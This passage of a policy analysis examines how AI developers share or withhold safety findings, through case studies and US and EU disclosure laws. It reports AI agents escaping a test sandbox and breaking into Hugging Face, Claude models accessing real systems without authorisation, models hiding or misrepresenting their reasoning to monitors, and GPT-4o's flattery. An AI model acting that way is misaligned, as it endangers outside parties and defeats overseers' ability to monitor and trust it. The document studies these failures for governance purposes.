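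The four companies couldn't veto this report, but each could have left the exercise without anyone being told, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they also would have allowed a fifth company to join and then leave after a bad result without readers finding out.

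### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked what developers would do with a model good enough to contribute to AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did.

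The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 thought models with advanced coding or research abilities would increasingly be reserved for companies or governments. This prediction is weaker than the one the ten made, because a firm can reserve its best model and still sell a good one to the public.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten people mentioned computing power, because chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities, a group of reasons that includes distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers.

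Money was also the main argument on the other side. Ten people said that developers need revenue and investors, and one of them, a start-up founder, thought researchers underestimate how expensive it is to hold a model back. Seven expected governments to step in if a company tried to keep such a model to itself. Three doubted that anyone could keep the model secret for long, since staff change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

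The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the exact proportions. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at a leading developer at the time, and four had done so before. The researchers also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

One interviewee predicted that developers would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. A year later, the leading firms do something at least partly similar. They sell good models and keep better ones, so the choice between "internal" and "public" was too simple.

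### What employees say now

By November 2026, some AI company employees thought the newest models should never be sold. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use, and some want the companies to stop training new ones.

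OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed having much stronger models in private.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the people who work at these companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. The gap the sources describe also sounds larger than five points on the AECI. Their accounts and Brinton's calculation could both be right, since the calculation stops in September and Mills describes more recent breakthroughs that shocked researchers. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and a test on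 which the public model scores 95% can't show how much better the private one is.

Developers show the public some of what their private models can do. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A competitor learned from the proof that Anthropic had made a large advance, but nobody outside the company could use it to find out whether the model deceives its users.

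### Reasons for silence

This shows that developers keep strong models and important evidence to themselves. It doesn't show that they do this to hide bad safety results or to learn from a rival's release first. Neither motive is among the three main reasons Field and colleagues' interviewees gave for keeping a model internal. But the interviewers asked about releasing models, not publishing tests, and an employee might not know the company's motives or might not want to disclose them.

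Government restrictions account for some of the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic held back Mythos voluntarily. Several explanations can fit even a single model. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 private because it was too specialised to sell, was dangerous, or would have helped competitors.

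The redactions in METR's assessment are a little easier to interpret. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up when it learns that another laboratory is ahead. If Anthropic had mainly feared that reaction, it would have wanted to hide that its progress had doubled. METR was free to publish that, but the details of how Anthropic did it were redacted. This fits a fear of being copied better than a fear of provoking a race, and Cotra's account of how closely competitors read each other's documents suggests that the first fear is reasonable.

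Fear of copying is a much worse explanation for what Anthropic left out in August, because saying that the speed-up might exceed a factor of 2 would have taught a competitor nothing about how to achieve it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid publicising a possibility it thought unlikely, or to avoid alarming rivals or regulators. The two versions of the report don't show which, and Anthropic has the drafts and emails that might.

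## Cases that test the asymmetry

Firms sometimes explain publicly what they did and why, and a dated account of one decision can reveal more about a motive than a scorecard can. The five cases run from April 2025 to September 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, so the dates are more trustworthy than the reasons they give. The cases bear on all three claims about the asymmetry: that a release informs rivals, that a private test doesn't, and that firms act on the difference.

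### An update that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

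OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from May 2, describes what the firm knew before it launched an update to its model. The update had done well on the firm's standard question sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the good results, and it chose to launch.

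More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The training and the trial therefore both erred toward flattery. In terms of Choi and colleagues' model, the precision of the formal tests was close to zero for this fault, however many people took part.

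Users exposed the fault within three days of release because it was common enough to notice in ordinary conversation. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement. The calculator hacking that OpenAI later measured in GPT-5.4 was much too rare for users to expose this way.

Rivals, like everyone else, could see the flattery but not its cause, which a developer would need to know to avoid the same mistake. OpenAI's first explanation, a short statement on April 29 titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Only the second mentioned the uneasy testers. If the update had gone well, outsiders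 would probably never have heard about them.

So the release showed rivals the symptom, while a private doubt stayed private until OpenAI had a public failure to explain. OpenAI's account contains nothing about what rivals did with the information. To remedy the failure of its private testing, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give some models a small early release, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try them.

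### What two rivals found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on August 27 and linked to Anthropic's results for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI learned a lot about how Claude differed from its own models. On questions designed to provoke made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they answered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Claude was generally easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety training), but it matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password from users who tried to extract it. VentureBeat reported that both firms found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to misuse than general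 chat models such as GPT-4.1.

An ordinary customer could have learned much of this without Anthropic's cooperation, because OpenAI ran all its tests on Claude through a public API. Cooperation did remove some obstacles, because each firm relaxed some of the filters around its models. It also let each firm see the other's tests, and so which questions the other had thought to ask, which a rival can't learn by using a model. OpenAI said it found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, including those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

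A rival can also easily misread its test results. Some of the prompts OpenAI used to attack Claude came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did well on these, as one would expect, since it may have different weaknesses that nobody was looking for. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once the researchers allowed for mistakes by their automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it wasn't trying to estimate how often the failures would happen in real use.

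It is hard to tell whether either firm changed anything as a result. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement in its models, but said the findings mostly matched research it was already doing and pointed to progress in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August. A company has reason to say it was already working on whatever its competitor found, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence either way.

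The exchange is good evidence for the first claim, and its restriction to released models fits the second. OpenAI must have been preparing GPT-5 during at least part of that summer, but its published comparison includes no GPT-5 results. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over the alleged breach of contract, so what a rival can learn from a release also depends on whether the developer will accept it as a customer.

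### Publishing findings without releasing the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million of free use between them. It also published a system card of about 244 pages, by the count of the guide site claudefa.st. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the launch a departure from how developers had previously released such models.

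Developers usually publish findings and release the model at about the same time, but the two inform outsiders in different ways. A firm that publishes findings chooses the tests, and it can report things that no customer could check, such as how the model behaves without its safeguards. When a firm releases a model, outsiders choose the questions, and they may find something that the firm missed or left out. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance and wrote little about it in the release notes, yet the public found the fault in days. The public had hundreds of pages of results for Mythos Preview but could not test the model for anything missing from them.

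Anthropic made part of its evidence checkable. It published technical details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it produces the same hash. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can therefore publish the details and prove that it had them in April. This delayed verification could work for other dangerous findings too, but not for claims about the model's general behaviour, which most readers had to take on trust.

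The launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, so even this limited release informed some rivals. OpenAI was not on the list.

Mythos Preview is a clear exception to the claim that private tests don't inform rivals, since Anthropic made its findings public. But the findings also advertised the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the "fear-based marketing" remark in an April 21 podcast, which Ding cites. A model that can outdo most security experts is frightening but also worth paying for. A developer gets no such benefit from announcing that its unreleased model deceives users, so the case is little evidence of whether firms would volunteer that kind of result on its own.

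What OpenAI did next looks like a response:

- On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that its programme for security professionals would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version less inclined to refuse security work.
- On April 30, Altman said that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, would go first to "critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, points out that he had mocked Anthropic for doing the same.
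- On June 22, OpenAI updated that model. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%.

Willison (2026) read the first of these steps as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. He may have been right, though he also noted that the programme began in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI said it was preparing for its own more capable models. It seems unlikely that the company trained a special version of GPT-5.4 and arranged to vet thousands of people within a week, but it could have brought an existing plan forward. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing its schedule as it stood on April 6.

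Even proof that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic would not show whether it was responding to the danger or to the benchmark scores that Anthropic had published with its warning. Ding also distinguishes giving defenders wider access from speeding up research, and only the second would count as pursuit. Both firms had increasingly capable models and the same worry about attackers, so they could have arrived at similar policies independently. By June 9, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing selective access as a strategy that the leading developers were converging on.

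Part of Anthropic's plan doesn't fit the choice between releasing a system and testing it privately, because the company intended to learn from releasing one system how to release another safely. It said it would first launch its new safeguards with a forthcoming, less dangerous Opus model and improve them there before offering anything as capable as Mythos to everyone. This avoids some of the risk of learning by release, provided that safeguards that work on the weaker model also work on the stronger one.

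### A private test that affected another company

In July 2026 a private test became public because it harmed another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had told the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still attribute it only to "an AI agent framework".

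The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities internally, with safeguards deliberately reduced, and they had escaped an environment meant to isolate them. The table shows who knew what before and after. The earlier dates became public only on August 26, through OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

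| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Some OpenAI staff |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and later resumes testing after repairs | OpenAI's security team |
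| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose model it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own tests | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research publish their own | The public |

About eight weeks passed between the first signs and OpenAI's disclosure. For part of that time, according to the company, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or how much it mattered. Economic models of private testing assume that a firm knows its own results, but here one team had seen warning signs that had not reached the people who needed them.

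It is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed the incident if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. OpenAI's own monitoring raised another alert on July 19, so it might well have found the break-in unaided and then had to decide whether to tell anyone. In fact, Hugging Face had published its account by then and outside investigators were at work, which made silence a poor option. The pressure continued afterwards, when Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it and described demands from across the industry for more.

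The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have had the system card that usually comes with a launch. Only a duty to report incidents or internal use could have covered it.

On July 23, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. On July 27 it told the organisations it could reach, and on July 30 it told the public. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that tests with internet access remained on hold while Anthropic reviewed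 its testing arrangements.

This is the clearest case here of a firm acting on safety news from a rival. The news led Anthropic to check its own tests and pause them rather than hurry. However, Anthropic learned it from a published account of a private test, not from a release. The case therefore supports the idea that firms act on what they learn from rivals, but not that they learn it mainly from releases. Anthropic also did not say that it had been waiting to see what happened to OpenAI.

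Developers that use the same testing company also share the risk of its mistakes, even if their models have little in common. Anthropic's three incidents all involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside company. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into a real website. On August 3, Britain's AI Security Institute reported separate unauthorised actions in its own tests, by models from OpenAI and another developer. OpenAI (2026) made both reports public on August 4.

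Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's. Its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its instructions had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic therefore saw the episode as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The distinction is reasonable, but it favours Anthropic, and one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

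### A rumour about a theorem

The last case concerns capability instead of safety. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It had been training a new internal model since August 28 and was impressed by the results. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it began trying the model on all the problems still open the same day it heard the rumour.

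About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 of them solved a Millennium Prize problem. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the proof on September 8. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the public could not use the model that produced the proof.

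The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and was partly wrong. They had solved a related problem about idealised fluids without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own work, when it contacted them to suggest announcing their results together. By then it had spent millions of dollars reacting to an exaggerated account of a rival's progress.

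In Ding's model, a rival's guesses about a competitor are right on average. But nothing ensures that rumours are right on average, and a firm that keeps its results private can't easily correct them. Secrecy could therefore provoke a stronger reaction than the truth would have. It's impossible to say whether it did here, because OpenAI might have been just as keen to compete if it had known exactly what the pair had proved.

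Altman was unusually frank in explaining the test: "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI also cited the new model's rapid improvement, and it would surely have tried the model on hard mathematics before long. But it seems to have chosen the timing and the problems because of the rumour.

Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that word of the pair's method, not just a rumour of their success, reached OpenAI before they could publish. The difference matters because a competitor can learn from a rumour only that something can be done, but can learn from a leaked method how to do it. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the work, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The public evidence doesn't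 settle the dispute. But a release may also inform the developer, which can learn from its product what its customers are working on, including those who work for its rivals.

The leak hurried the other side too. Willison (2026) describes the results that Buckmaster and Alpöge put out on September 8 as "hastily published".

This case weakens the claim that private results stay private and supports the claim that firms act on what they learn about each other. But OpenAI learned about a competitor's ability, not about a danger. It moved computing power to a mathematical problem for a few days, and its account gives no sign that it released anything earlier or cut a safety test short.

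### Why the cases can't be counted

The public knows about these episodes because users noticed a fault, two firms agreed to publish, one firm wanted to issue a warning, a victim detected a break-in, and people gossiped about mathematics. A private test that ended badly but hurt nobody outside the firm would usually leave no public trace, and nor would a decision to postpone a release to watch a rival's. Ten known failures would imply about 20 in total if half of all failures in private testing became public, but 1,000 if one in a hundred did, and nobody can tell from the known cases which rate is closer to the truth.

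The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar point about the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that two disclosures nine days apart did not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures were also not independent. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI made its disclosure five days after Hugging Face made its own.

Anthropic's search is more informative than the other evidence because it started from the tests rather than from the failures. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to outside systems, or about one in 23,500. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* notes that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected the activity at the time. Until July 23, then, Anthropic knew of no such incidents, although at least three had occurred. This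 rate covers only one firm's cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet, so it can't be applied to other developers or other dangers. Anthropic urged its competitors to do similar reviews. If a developer never does one, it will have nothing to report, and outsiders won't be able to distinguish it from a developer whose tests all stayed contained.

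## Disclosure laws and proposals

Anthropic voluntarily searched its test records and published what it found. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some disclosure. How these laws affect the gap between what firms reveal about released systems and about privately tested ones depends mostly on the disclosure trigger, the event that obliges a firm to report. If the trigger is release, a firm that keeps its system in-house does not have to report anything.

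The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws share most of their wording. They cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They impose the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

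| Trigger | Where | What the firm must report | Who sees it | Covers a model the firm never releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | California, New York, Illinois | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions | No |
| Release in the EU | EU | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Usually not |
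| Internal use | California, New York, Illinois | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | A state office | Yes |
| Critical safety incident | California (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) | What happened and why it qualifies | A state office, then the public as anonymous totals | Yes |
| Each year from 2028 | Illinois | An outside audit of compliance | The auditor in full, the public with redactions | Partly |

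*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. The laws' future is uncertain. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit such laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

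### What a firm must publish when it releases

A large developer must publish its risk summaries before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The summaries must cover catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. GPT-4o's flattery would be outside this definition, so a developer could leave a similar fault out of its report.

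A limited release can count as deployment. Deployment means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software, so that kind of access would seem to require a public report. Lending a model to METR for testing would not, because the main purpose is evaluation.

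These reports add to the information a releasing firm gives away. As in the earlier example, suppose two firms each have a prior risk of 30%, their tests catch 60% of unsafe systems, and the risk correlation is 0.5. Both get a clean result. One releases its system and publishes its result, while the other waits. Even before anyone learns anything from using the released system, the waiting firm's estimate of its own risk falls from 14.6% to 10.3%, assuming the two tests make independent mistakes. The releasing firm's estimate stays at 14.6% because its rival has published nothing.

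Customers gain more from the report than the rival does, because it lowers their estimate for the released system from 30% to 14.6%. The asymmetry is therefore a better argument for extending disclosure to the waiting firm than for exempting the releasing firm.

### What a firm must report about internal use

A separate provision of SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any different schedule.

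Developers submit these summaries to the state through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only staff with a specific need may read them, and they are exempt from public records requests, so rivals and customers learn nothing from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that "mere transparency is insufficient", regardless of who receives the information.

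The duty also depends on whether the developer has made an assessment. None of the three laws prescribes particular tests for internal models. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and then to follow it (in Illinois, from 2028). A developer must therefore run monthly tests if its framework promises them, but if it promises only an annual review, it may have nothing new to send in the other three quarters.

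Confidential reporting should make pursuit less likely, as in Ding's model. But in that model the reports reach defenders, and these laws don't provide for sharing reports with them. New York's law explicitly lets its office pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's and Illinois's corresponding clauses mention incident reports but not these summaries.

### Firms that the rules miss

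A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not count as a large frontier developer, so it would not have to give the state a summary of the risks of internal use. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

New York's original law would have been harder to escape by keeping a system private. It defined large developers by their computing, but an amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. A revenue threshold protects small businesses from costs they can't afford, but it also exempts a rich firm that earns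 little because it has chosen not to release anything. Legislators could avoid this by counting what a firm spends on computing as well as what it earns.

Foreign firms pose a similar problem. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, effectively every major developer in the world. But New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. If a Chinese company offers one model to New Yorkers and keeps a better one on its computers in China, the law covers only the first. The California and Illinois laws don't limit their reporting duties this way, but either state would struggle to inspect a private model overseas.

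### What counts as an incident

All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

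The last of these excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it.

By this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. No death or injury is known, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for reporting would be deception. The exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents deceived the company and that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's three incidents, in which models used an internet connection that had been left open, seem even less likely to meet the definition. The laws also don't require a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model broke into.

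California gives a developer 15 days to report a reportable incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. It may be hard to say when a company has learned of an incident. At OpenAI, on-call staff saw an alert weeks before the company connected its tests to the break-in. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

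CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that SB 53's transparency measures don't give the public full visibility. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company also need not tell the state about a specific and substantial danger if it hasn't yet led to an incident. The law instead protects certain employees who report such dangers, but not outside evaluators.

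### What an auditor will see in Illinois

Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. The audit could expose a developer that skipped promised tests of an unreleased model, a lapse that customers and rivals could not discover.

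But a compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its systems are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean audit. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit this conflict by forbidding either side from having a financial stake in the other and by banning payments that depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

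The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law gives the state access only to a redacted copy, so the auditor could know more than the government does, although another clause assumes that the state might hold an unredacted copy.

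California considered a similar rule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies outside the EU if they supply models there. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

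The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it promise to give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore learn much more about a model than European customers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

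Some of the EU's duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, and the code calls on signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. But these duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) suggests that the Act also doesn't cover a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

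It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses internally to help train its next commercial model, because such a model might be essential to a product that the company sells. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments for both readings. Until the Commission or a court decides, a developer that wants to keep such a model private can argue that it has no duty to report the model to the EU.

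### Evidence of compliance

After almost a year of SB 53, the public still can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. California's first anonymous summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. For now, outsiders can check little beyond the documents developers publish.

In February 2026, one such check led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, the company's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

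The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card. But it shows a weakness of making firms obey rules they write themselves. Breaches of precise promises are easier to detect, so developers have a reason to make vague ones. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The American penalties are small for a large developer. California can fine one up to $1 million for each violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of a year's sales. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company.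 Hiding a bad result could easily be worth more than $1 million to a large developer, so the American laws probably depend more on the embarrassment of being caught than on the fines.

### Testing before internal use

Laws that require public reports at release follow the usual approach to product safety. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* gives the example of a faulty brake line, which poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road. An AI system can be dangerous before release, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened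 inside the firm.

METR recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, test it for dangerous capabilities before using it widely in-house. It also recommends that they secure and monitor the model from the beginning, and publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities, including in models they don't release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) share the concern about internal use because they expect companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first.

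In the Hugging Face break-in, a model that OpenAI never meant to release did harm outside the company, as METR had warned could happen. But the break-in happened during a safety test, so testing earlier isn't enough if the test environment can't contain the model.

The main objection to METR's transparency proposals is that a developer that announces it has an unusually dangerous model tells thieves what to steal. METR accepts that secrecy gives some protection, and compares responsible disclosure to the way researchers delay publicising a newly discovered software flaw. A developer can keep its latest model's capabilities secret and still explain who decides whether a model is safe enough to use and what tests it must pass. Outsiders could then judge these procedures, but they would still have to trust someone else to say whether the developer followed them.

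SB 53 adopted part of this approach. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", though the developer decides what counts as extensive.

### Warning defenders and other developers

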